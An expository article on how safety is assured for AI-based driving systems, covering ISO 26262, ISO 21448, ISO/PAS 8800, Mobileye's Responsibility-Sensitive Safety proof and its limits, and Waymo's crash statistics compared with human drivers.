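ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, including their software. Engineers first list the ways a malfunction could cause harm, then rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

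These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official table, which is equivalent to adding the ratings when none is zero. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals are labeled QM, for "quality management", meaning the maker's ordinary quality control is enough. Unintended airbag deployment is an ASIL D risk, and a brake light failure is ASIL B.

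Electronic parts eventually fail at random, and the standard limits how often this can happen. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit as 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. At the ASIL D limit, a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would have about four such failures a year. The hardware must also meet targets for fault coverage. For ASIL D, the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists targets of at least 99% for faults that could be dangerous by themselves and at least 90% for latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault occurs.

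ISO 26262 has no such limit for software. Software fails systematically rather than at random, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*). The standard therefore prescribes development methods. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 of them, including coding rules, inspections and tests, and the recommendations depend on the ASIL. Developers break each safety goal down into written requirements for individual software units, then check every unit against them. Salay and Czarnecki summarise the principle as being that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

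An ASIL D rating for software has therefore never stood for a proof or a measured failure rate. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, reviewed a draft for the US Department of Transportation and called good process and good architecture "necessary but not sufficient" for system safety. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, added that the standard sets no performance targets for the finished product. The standard also defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk" without defining that phrase. The process did, however, let assessors with a complete written specification trace each unit's behaviour back to the hazard it was supposed to prevent.

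### What a trained network cannot supply

Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that perception does not fit this process, because no complete specification of a pedestrian exists. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) worked out the consequences for the standard in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. A specification covers every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has seen, while a training set covers only its own examples. Those examples may not represent real driving conditions, and they often include few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. Training also cannot replace verification, because it fits the network to the examples whether or not they are adequate.

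By one count, ISO 26262 contains 75 software techniques, and 34 of them apply to individual units. About 40% of those make no sense for a trained network, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others work unchanged or after adaptation. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues put the result more favourably in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), saying that engineers can use about 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques, directly or after adaptation. They also note that the count does not measure how well these techniques catch the errors that trained networks make.

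A raw count of methods is a poor measure of the loss, since a network that has no variable names is no less safe without a rule about them. Salay and Czarnecki's follow-up is more informative because it separates two causes. It weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and calculates the share that would remain usable.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
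|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Complete specification, but nobody can read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testers can run software that has no specification, but they often have no rule for deciding whether its output is correct. Reviewers cannot inspect the software's logic if they cannot read its implementation. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has both problems, so its shares cannot exceed the lower figure in each column.

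Salay and Czarnecki proposed checking at the start of development whether a safety requirement can be specified completely. If it can, engineers should program it. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely, because radar and laser sensors can find an obstacle without identifying it, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot. Partial specifications can still help with pedestrians. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests filtering out any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall, and limiting a network to a set of actions known to be safe, which is a form of run-time assurance. It also advises against end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, because they have no stable, separate units that engineers can specify and check.

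### ISO 21448 and residual risk

ISO 26262 had excluded poor performance from the start. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*, an early edition of one part, excludes "nominal performance" from its scope, even for brakes and adaptive cruise control. ISO kept the exclusion in the 2018 edition. Van Eikema Hommes had warned in 2012 that a system can be unsafe even when no component fails. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF for "safety of the intended functionality", addresses that gap by covering functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. According to Radlak and colleagues, a preliminary version of the standard applied only to the two lowest levels of automation, in which a human driver remains in charge.

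The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Suppose a camera misses obstacles when the sun is low. Until someone discovers this, low sun is an unknown unsafe scenario. If a test drive reveals the problem, low sun becomes a known unsafe scenario, and adding radar may make it a known safe one. Engineers try to find and fix as many unsafe scenarios as possible and gather evidence that the undiscovered ones are rare.

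Nobody can list the undiscovered scenarios, so makers have to argue that the residual risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several principles for making this argument. One requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one, and another requires its safety benefits to outweigh any risks it adds. Operators of driverless cars make a similar comparison using accident statistics. The maker then turns the chosen principle into numerical targets for simulations and road tests.

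Kläs and colleagues give an example of what meeting such a target involves. The probability that a network misses a stop sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.002, and the engineers want to be 99.99% confident that it is. If they test the network on 100,000 images of stop signs, they can accept no more than 148 such misses. This assumes that the images represent the roads where people will use the car, which in the example are public streets in Germany.

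Some use will fall outside that scope, for instance when a driver crosses into France or the authorities redesign the sign. No test covers these cases, so Kläs and colleagues count all of them as failures, much as Littlewood and Strigini suggested doing for proofs whose assumptions may not hold. If one use in 2,000 is out of scope, the permitted failure rate on German streets falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. If the share reached one in 500, even a perfect test result would not be enough. Engineers usually can't estimate the share from statistics alone and need expert judgement.

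### Hazards from software rated QM

The two standards can treat the same software very differently. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm describe a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software determines whether the car is on a motorway. In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, and the software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

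Under ISO 26262, the event in the example is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total is 6, so the software is labeled QM (quality management), on the reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, a hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a residual risk assessment, however rare the situation. In the example, this adds a requirement that the car confirm its location with several kinds of sensor.

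Abbaspour and colleagues constructed this case and assume that the residual risk is too high, so it isn't evidence of how often QM software causes accidents. But it does show how much the classification depends on the ratings, since raising any one of the three by a single step would give ASIL A. It is debatable whether a car is "normally controllable" when the driver's hands are off the wheel. Van Eikema Hommes suggested in 2012 that engineers use severity alone, because estimates of exposure can be subjective.

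Under the proposed numbers, safety also depends heavily on the driver and the car's other systems. The software is allowed to misjudge whether it is on a permitted road once in ten hours, while the example given for an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres per hour, that allows one software error every 1,000 kilometres, so the driver and the other systems would have to prevent harm from 999 of every 1,000 errors.

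### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

ISO 21448 works mainly at the level of the whole vehicle and gives software developers little detail. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to cover AI in safety-related vehicle functions, while ISO 26262 continues to govern hardware failures and conventional software errors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to software that estimates a battery's charge. The AI model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800, and the rest falls under ISO 26262. The function uses no complex sensors, so the engineers don't need ISO 21448.

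ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) states in its introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project must instead write its own assurance argument, a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle.

The document sets out a life cycle for producing the evidence. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose a design, and specify and check the data. They then train the model, test it alone and inside the vehicle, and analyse the causes of its errors. After release, they monitor the cars and periodically re-evaluate the argument. If they modify the model, they must approve it again before deploying it.

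### A stop-sign detector from requirement to evidence

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, works through this process for a network that finds road signs in video images. The requirements become more technical at each stage.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
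| Detector | Finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| Detector | Reports no stop sign in over 99% of frames without one |
| Detector | Places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Network | Scores at least 0.90 for mean average precision |
| Network | Keeps that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |

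Each step loses some information. A detector can meet the 95% requirement and still miss one stop sign in 20 completely, if it finds the other 19 in every frame and all the signs are in view for equally long. At 30 frames per second, the allowance for false reports would permit about one every three seconds, so the tracking software must reject isolated reports. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false reports and position errors in one score, so good results on one can hide poor results on another. Hawkins says that engineers must justify 0.90 as sufficient for all three detector requirements, but gives no calculation.

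Under the data requirements, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show signs found on British roads, and represent every viable combination of the listed conditions. The dataset has about 52,000 images from Germany, taken with a different but comparable camera and covering 43 types of sign. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use. They had too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic images. They used generative AI for rain and glare and simple formulas for fog, and checked a random sample of the AI-generated images.

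Full coverage is difficult because the listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across the 43 types of sign, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are not viable, but the data can hardly contain several real examples of each of the others.

The developers started from a network used in an autonomous truck, trained many candidates, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false reports. People outside the development team then prepared a separate verification set, with extra images of difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Using DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, the developers also found that the network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins notes that such results might lead the maker to limit how much fog the vehicle may operate in, which would narrow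 its operational design domain.

The finished argument links each piece of evidence to a requirement, so a reader can see where the support is weak. Its central claim is still empirical, because it depends on measured performance and on British roads resembling edited German images.

### Weakening or extension

The newer documents add assurance for hazards such as an overlooked pedestrian. ISO 26262 explicitly excluded these hazards, even for hand-written software. Car makers now have to set performance targets for perception and collect evidence that they are met, which ISO 26262 never required. Nobody could write a full specification for a pedestrian detector, so car makers did not give one up when they adopted trained detectors.

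Assurance for the software component itself became weaker. An assessor who traces a trained network's behaviour reaches a data set and a test score instead of the written rule that the older process provided. Companies also have more freedom to choose what evidence they provide, so two detectors that conform to ISO/PAS 8800 may rest on very different evidence. This loss is hardest to justify when engineers could have specified and programmed the task, a case that Salay and Czarnecki's gate would exclude. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, is stricter and recommends against any use of AI in safety systems, according to Radlak and colleagues.

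Researchers described the conflict years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, and one of that document's annexes lists the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. How much evidence is enough remains an open question. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, reported that the industry had no consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned component. It added that readers often cannot tell what level of residual risk an argument has established, and that the answer frequently depends on expert judgement. ISO/PAS 8800 left that judgement to each project.

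A vehicle's safety is harder to judge when it contains a large language model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for such a vehicle, with delayed steering as the hazard, and finds that the existing solutions for both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete.

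## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proof about driving that leaves out perception

Under ISO 21448, a car maker argues from tests that the remaining risk is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, wanted to replace much of that argument with a proof. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. Confirming the target on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

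"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" splits driving into perception, which turns sensor data into a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds, and planning, which uses the list to decide how to drive. For planning, it offers a mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and a proof. For perception, it offers a statistical argument and supports the main assumption with examples but no data.

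### The rules and the proof

RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. No system can guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour steers into it. The five rules of RSS state the legal duty of care mathematically. A driver must not hit a car from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way when someone else fails to yield. The driver must also take care where something blocks the view, and must avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

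In a single lane, a following car must stay far enough back to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. If the gap falls below this minimum, the following car must make a "proper response". During a short response time, it may still accelerate, up to a stated limit. It must then brake at no less than a stated rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction over time.

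1. The follower may start driving only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe, no collision can happen, because the gap must become unsafe before it reaches zero.
3. At the instant the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, even if the leader brakes as hard as the model allows.
4. The follower therefore regains a safe gap or stops without touching the leader, and the argument starts again.

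This is a worst-case guarantee. The follower never hits the leader, however long the drive, as long as the leader never brakes harder than assumed and never reverses.

RSS extends the idea to several lanes by adding a minimum sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. In traffic, each neighbouring car imposes a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose the rules carefully for this to work, because a rule that also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind could conflict with braking for the car in front.

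The model defines a driver as responsible for a crash if that driver failed to respond properly, so a car that follows the rules is by definition never to blame. The mathematics is needed to show that the rules don't contradict each other, and that no collisions occur if every road user follows them. When some road users break the rules, blocked views can lead to a crash for which neither party is responsible. For example, a car may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle, which the car behind then hits.

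### The minimum following distance

Suppose the follower travels at speed v and the leader at speed w. The follower's response time is t, its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and it then brakes at b or more. The leader brakes at c at most. In the worst case, the follower covers vt + ½at² during the response time and reaches a speed of v + at. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed s needs a distance of s²/2b to stop. The gap must cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, so the minimum is

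d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2c,

or zero if this is negative.

For example, two cars might be travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second. The follower accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that second, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The formula gives a safe distance of 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. The cars cover that distance in 3.7 seconds, nearly twice the gap in the two-second rule. Changing a single value changes the result considerably.

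| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 111 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² at least | 66 m |
| Response time is half a second | 83 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while responding | 86 m |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 123 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 168 m |
| Follower is on ice and brakes at only 1 m/s² | 520 m |

If engineers assume the car in front will brake at 8 m/s² and it actually brakes at 10 m/s², a car following 111 metres behind can hit it at 34 km/h without having broken any rule.

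The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. This is enough when the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's maximum, as the proof assumes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, found that if the follower has the better brakes, the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop. Suppose a lorry ahead can brake at 4 m/s² at most and the follower brakes at 8, with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the follower needs 9.6 metres because it is still accelerating while the lorry slows down. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected formula.

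### Multiplying the error rates of separate sensors

The formula uses a distance and two speeds, which in a driverless car come largely from learned components. If the perception system misses a stationary car, the planner can follow every rule and still drive into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a car with a "provably safe" policy could still cause an accident because of sensing mistakes or hardware and software failures, and their guarantee is probabilistic when these failures are included.

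The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety paper sets a target of less than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours, a rate too low to test directly in practice. It proposes building three perception systems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour. The majority misses it only if at least two systems do. There are three pairs of systems, so if each pair fails together with probability at most kp², the majority fails with probability at most 3kp². False alarms, which can make the car brake for no reason, add at most the same amount, so the total is at most 6kp².

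The constant k measures how far the systems are from independence. If they are independent, k is 1, and each system can err as often as once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that around 100,000 hours of data would be enough, instead of a billion. They argued that errors would be nearly independent because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they expected the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. They gave no measured value for k.

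A simpler version with two systems shows how much the result depends on independence. Suppose each system misses a danger once in 30,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in 900 million hours. Now suppose that one hour in a thousand has unusually bad conditions, such as heavy spray at dusk, and that half of each system's misses happen in those hours. In a bad hour, each system fails with probability 1/60, and if their misses are otherwise independent, both fail with probability 1/3,600. Since one hour in a thousand is bad, both fail together about once in 3.6 million hours, 250 times as often as if their misses were fully independent. Each system's own failure rate is still one in 30,000 hours, so testing them separately would not reveal the higher joint rate.

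Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) approximate the joint failure rate as rp + p² in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, where p is each system's failure rate and r is the correlation between the two systems' failures. In the example above, r is only about 0.008. They also calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which removes the advantage of testing the parts.

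To see what correlations occur in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs. Even with separate training data and different designs, the correlations were about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Showing the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation further, but not to the level a camera and radar would need, which is far below 0.01. Both networks in a pair did the same job on toy images, so these figures are weak evidence about a camera paired with a radar. Still, nobody can simply assume that the camera and radar would have such a low correlation.

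The safety engineer Philip Koopman made a similar objection in October 2017. The Ars Technica article *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem* (2018) reports that he praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar failures would be independent enough for the argument to hold. The article also quotes the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who points out that the software combining the sensors can introduce its own errors. Butler and Finelli had raised the independence problem for redundant software in 1993.

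Mobileye kept the approach and has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar. It plans to combine the two systems. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the combination to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. In *True Redundancy*, Mobileye promises a "significantly higher mean time between failures", which is a more modest claim than one error in a billion hours.

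### Blame, harm and the choice of limits

Some critics saw RSS as a way to protect manufacturers from liability. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) replied that under RSS, a car with a green light may not hit another car that is blocking the junction, and that it may cross a solid line to escape a collision. It may not avoid one crash by causing another, even a milder one, because it could misjudge the severity. Shashua challenged critics to find an accident where blame under RSS differs from common sense. Mobileye had found none in 37 types of crash that cover 99.4% of the six million crashes in a US government study.

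That comparison tests whether the model assigns blame sensibly, but assigning blame sensibly doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In one of the original paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it can approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". A careful driver would probably slow down if the pedestrian were a small child. The RSS rule about avoiding crashes still applies, but by the time the pedestrian steps out, the car may be going too fast to avoid one.

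The limits on other people's behaviour are also a choice, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. They note that assuming a very high limit on the leader's braking is safer but makes the driving extremely defensive, and they want regulators to settle the values. Koopman and colleagues show how difficult this is. Their minimum distances for two cars at 25 metres per second range from 1.4 metres, when the follower has excellent grip and the leader poor grip, to 727 metres in the opposite case. The follower can't know how well the leader can brake, and may not know how well its own brakes will work after driving through a puddle. A cargo spill or a boulder falling onto the road can also violate the assumptions.

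Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hills, and proving safety separately in each. The proof stays intact, and the remaining uncertainty is confined to one empirical question, whether the car has correctly identified which part it is in. They warn that labelling a value as the worst case when it is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". Engineers risk doing this because they often have to take these values from data. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, for example, derived limits on road users' movements from recorded traffic. A proof that uses such limits covers every movement within them, but only the recordings support the belief that people will stay within them.

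### From RSS to IEEE 2846

Mobileye wanted the whole industry to adopt the model. The engineering association IEEE began work on a standard titled "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision-Making". According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors on the 2019 study, led the working group, and Intel contributed RSS as a starting point.

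IEEE 2846, the standard that IEEE published in April 2022, is much narrower. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' movements that a safety model must consider in certain scenarios. IEEE's working group states that the standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that it neither prescribes how the car itself should behave nor ensures that two conforming cars are safe around each other. RSS had offered a guarantee of such mutual safety for cars that follow its rules. IEEE thus standardised the kind of assumptions that RSS needs, but not its theorem. The working group has since completed an amendment and a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, which covers how to choose and validate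 values for the assumptions.

RSS remains in use. Mobileye still lists it among its technologies in 2026, and researchers are still extending it, for instance to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes a less restrictive version that allows a car to swerve as well as brake.

Some descriptions of RSS overstate what was proved. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, under the model's assumptions, a car's planning decisions "will never lead to a dangerous situation". The original proof allows for dangerous situations and concerns how to respond to them. In *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023), Mobileye called RSS a "comprehensive" model for autonomous vehicle safety, although the proof leaves out perception.

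### Driving systems trained end to end

The RSS proof depends on keeping perception and planning separate. End-to-end networks, which go straight from sensor data to driving commands, don't have to produce a list of road users, so there may be no distances or speeds to put into the formula. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public research on these systems improves benchmark results rather than providing formal guarantees, and predicts that practical systems will need run-time assurance.

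RSS can still help there, as a check on the network's output. Its rules can determine whether a proposed command is acceptable, provided the distances and speeds are right and other road users stay within the assumed limits. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard of this general kind, which compares each command with explicit traffic rules and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. Engineers can always trace a correction to the rule that caused it. However, the guard works only with networks that expose information about the scene, and it cannot apply the rules about cyclists to a cyclist missing from that information.

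A safety layer with its own sensors could catch some of these omissions, but its designers would again have to show that it rarely fails at the same time as the network. Other errors don't involve distances. For example, a car can take the wrong turn at a junction while keeping a safe distance from every other vehicle. Some recent driving systems build on models that process both images and language. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that RSS and similar monitors are not designed to detect when such a system misunderstands a direction or describes something that isn't there.

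## Driverless cars on the road and accident statistics as the safety claim

A proof about planning, such as RSS, does not show how often the whole car crashes. Companies that run driverless taxis publicly claim, based on accident statistics, that their cars crash less often per mile than human drivers. This claim covers perception, planning and hardware together.

Comparing the accident rates of driverless cars and human drivers replaced engineers' own targets, such as the one death per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted. It did not replace an older proof of safety, because none was ever required of human drivers. A new driver passes a short test, and the authorities then rely on licences, insurance and the courts.

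### How many miles a death rate needs

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

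That mileage is only enough to rule out a death rate higher than the human one. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

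Companies therefore put the cars on the road based on other evidence and collected the statistics afterwards. They also counted events more common than deaths, such as injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough for a fleet to show a difference within a few million miles.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the most detailed record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

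The table gives the results. The intervals follow from Waymo's counts if the human rate is treated as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
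| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven, excluding motorways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. It doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense districts.

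Waymo's own staff did this analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has done a separate study with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then dropped about a quarter of those because the car was off the public road, a human was driving it, or nothing that counts as a crash had happened.

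They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, because the companies had to report every scrape and human drivers do not. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo crashed 68% less often.

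Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement about reporting is subjective, though they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also had to rely on the company's own mileage figures. Still, insurance data also favour Waymo. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

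Most of the crash types that became rarer are ones a driver can prevent by paying attention and giving way. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all driverless operators. Because it doesn't use mileage figures, it can include companies that keep theirs private, but it cannot show whether any operator's cars are safer than human drivers.

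### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its early record of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles was weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

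The newer total of 271 million miles is more informative. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is still missing. If all three were fatal, that would be weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, the chance of a result that low falls to about 2%. These figures are rough because the mix of cities has changed.

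Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they assumed no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody suggests that the Waymo caused the crash. But if fatal crashes count regardless of fault, as in the rest of Waymo's comparison, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

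### Disputes over the benchmark, the roads and the software

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues also write that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

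Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars change the number of crashes today. It would also like to compare them with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half of the injury crashes. Everyone else would then crash at 56% of the average rate, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 68%, which is still large. The insurance study also used a stricter benchmark, people driving recent car models, and the reductions in claims hardly changed, at 86% and 90%.

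In San Francisco, at least, the crash rate depends more on which roads are counted than on who or what is driving. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. With the same correction, the two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so differences in definitions cannot explain the San Francisco gap. The gap most likely exists because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time.

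Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but it makes the size of the reduction depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen. Using the harsher, unadjusted regional benchmark, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix. For injury crashes in San Francisco, their figures still imply a reduction of about 76%. Waymo therefore has fewer crashes under either benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

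Both sides of the comparison exclude motorways, where Waymo had driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injuries.

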